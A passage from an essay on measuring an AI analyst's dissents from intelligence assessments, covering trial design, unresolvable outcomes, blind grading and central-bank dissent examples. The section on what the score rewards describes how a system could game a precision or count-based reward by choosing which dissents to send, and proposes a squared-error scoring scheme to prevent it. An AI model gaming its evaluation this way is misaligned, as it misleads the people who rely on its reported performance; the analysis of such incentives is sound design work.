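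The lenient rate could still be better after such a fall. At 60%, its readers would correct an average of 4.8 of the eight errors it flagged, compared with four of the strict system's five. But they would have to read 20 more dissents, at two hours each, to correct an average of 0.8 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The trial would also provide a figure for the credibility lost with each extra dissent. A fall of 20 percentage points over 20 extra dissents is one point each, the same as the guess in the earlier calculation.

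This design changes both the number of dissents and their precision at once, so it can't show which one made readers less responsive. A third group could receive 27 dissents with the strict system's precision, though that would require at least 19 planted errors instead of ten. The trial should also include some errors that aren't flagged by a dissent in any group, to test whether readers stop checking when the system doesn't dissent.

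Practice readers would know that nothing terrible could happen, and two months may be too short for fatigue to develop. The results would still be much more relevant than evidence from doctors or tornado warnings.

### Outcomes that are hard to score

Many intelligence judgments never resolve, because a foreign leader's intentions may stay secret or a phrase like "over the coming years" may set no end date. Suppose a system sends 47 dissents, of which 14 prove right, 13 prove wrong and 20 remain unresolved. Its precision is 52% on the resolved cases, but could be anywhere from 30% to 72% across all 47. The agency should publish that range, because dissents about secret intentions are harder to resolve and probably harder to get right. Each dissent should also name a date and an observable sign that would settle it, which would reduce the problem as long as the sign bears on the judgment.

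A dissent can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. If it warns of an attack and the government reinforces the border, the attack may never come, and the dissent will look false. If the drafters correct the judgment before publishing it, there is no longer an error to count. Silent running, in which dissents are recorded but not shared, avoids both problems. Once dissents are shared, scorers should use the judgment as it stood before the dissent and record what anyone did in response. Dissents about existing facts, such as how many missiles a country has, are easier to score because a warning can't change the answer.

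Even a dissent with a clear outcome may have been right by accident. In *Statement on My FOMC Dissent*, Minneapolis Fed president Kashkari (2026) gave several reasons for wanting higher rates that July, including a series of supply shocks and extra demand from data-centre investment. Dallas Fed president Lorie Logan, who also dissented, argued that monetary policy was not restraining the economy, according to Axios' *Fed rates dissenters make their case for higher rates* (2026). The September rise matched all the dissenters' votes but didn't show whose explanation was correct. Because they published their reasons, others can check each one.

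An AI analyst should likewise list its main reasons in a form that somebody can check. Reviewers should grade them without knowing the outcome, since almost any argument looks better once its conclusion has come true. Each dissent needs more than one reviewer. The journal editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research by Marcoci and colleagues on how consistently people apply US intelligence standards to finished products. Single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment took at least three. If each reviewer spent an hour on each dissent, three reviewers would need a total of 141 hours to grade 47 dissents.

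Dissents can also be well reasoned and wrong. In February 2026, four of the Bank of England's nine rate-setters voted for a cut, according to *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes*. In March all nine voted to hold, and by June two wanted a rise. The February minority may have made a sensible case before new events changed the outlook. If an agency scored only outcomes, it might raise a system's threshold for dissent even though the system was reasoning well in a volatile period.

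### What the score rewards

Any measure that affects a system's training or budget will change how the system behaves. If developers reward precision alone, the strict system could improve its score by sending only the five dissents it is most confident in. If all five were right, precision would rise from about 72% to 100%, but the hit rate would fall from 50% to 10%. Rewarding the number of dissents, or the hit rate alone, would push the system towards dissenting from everything.

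A better method is to score the system's probability for every judgment, whether or not it dissents, and compare its scores with the agencies'. Suppose the agencies put the chance of an attack at 10% and the system puts it at 40%. If the attack happens, the agencies' squared error is 0.81 and the system's is 0.36, so the system gains 0.45. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the system loses 0.15. The system has the lower average error only if the true chance is above 25%, the midpoint between the two estimates.

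Under this scheme, a system that copied the agencies would score zero, and one that exaggerated its disagreements would lose points. The agency could multiply each score by the stakes that officials set when they commissioned the estimate. Because separate software would apply the threshold, the model could not raise its score by sending more or fewer dissents.

Managers who want to show that the system is useful may choose easy subjects for the test, and drafters who dislike being proved wrong may write judgments too vague to score. Research by Meade and Stasavage, cited by Horváth and colleagues, found that Fed officials became less willing to voice dissenting opinions after the Fed decided to publish full transcripts of its meetings. An agency should therefore track what share of its judgments can be scored. If that share falls after the AI analyst arrives, drafters may be avoiding the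 test even if the system's precision looks unchanged.
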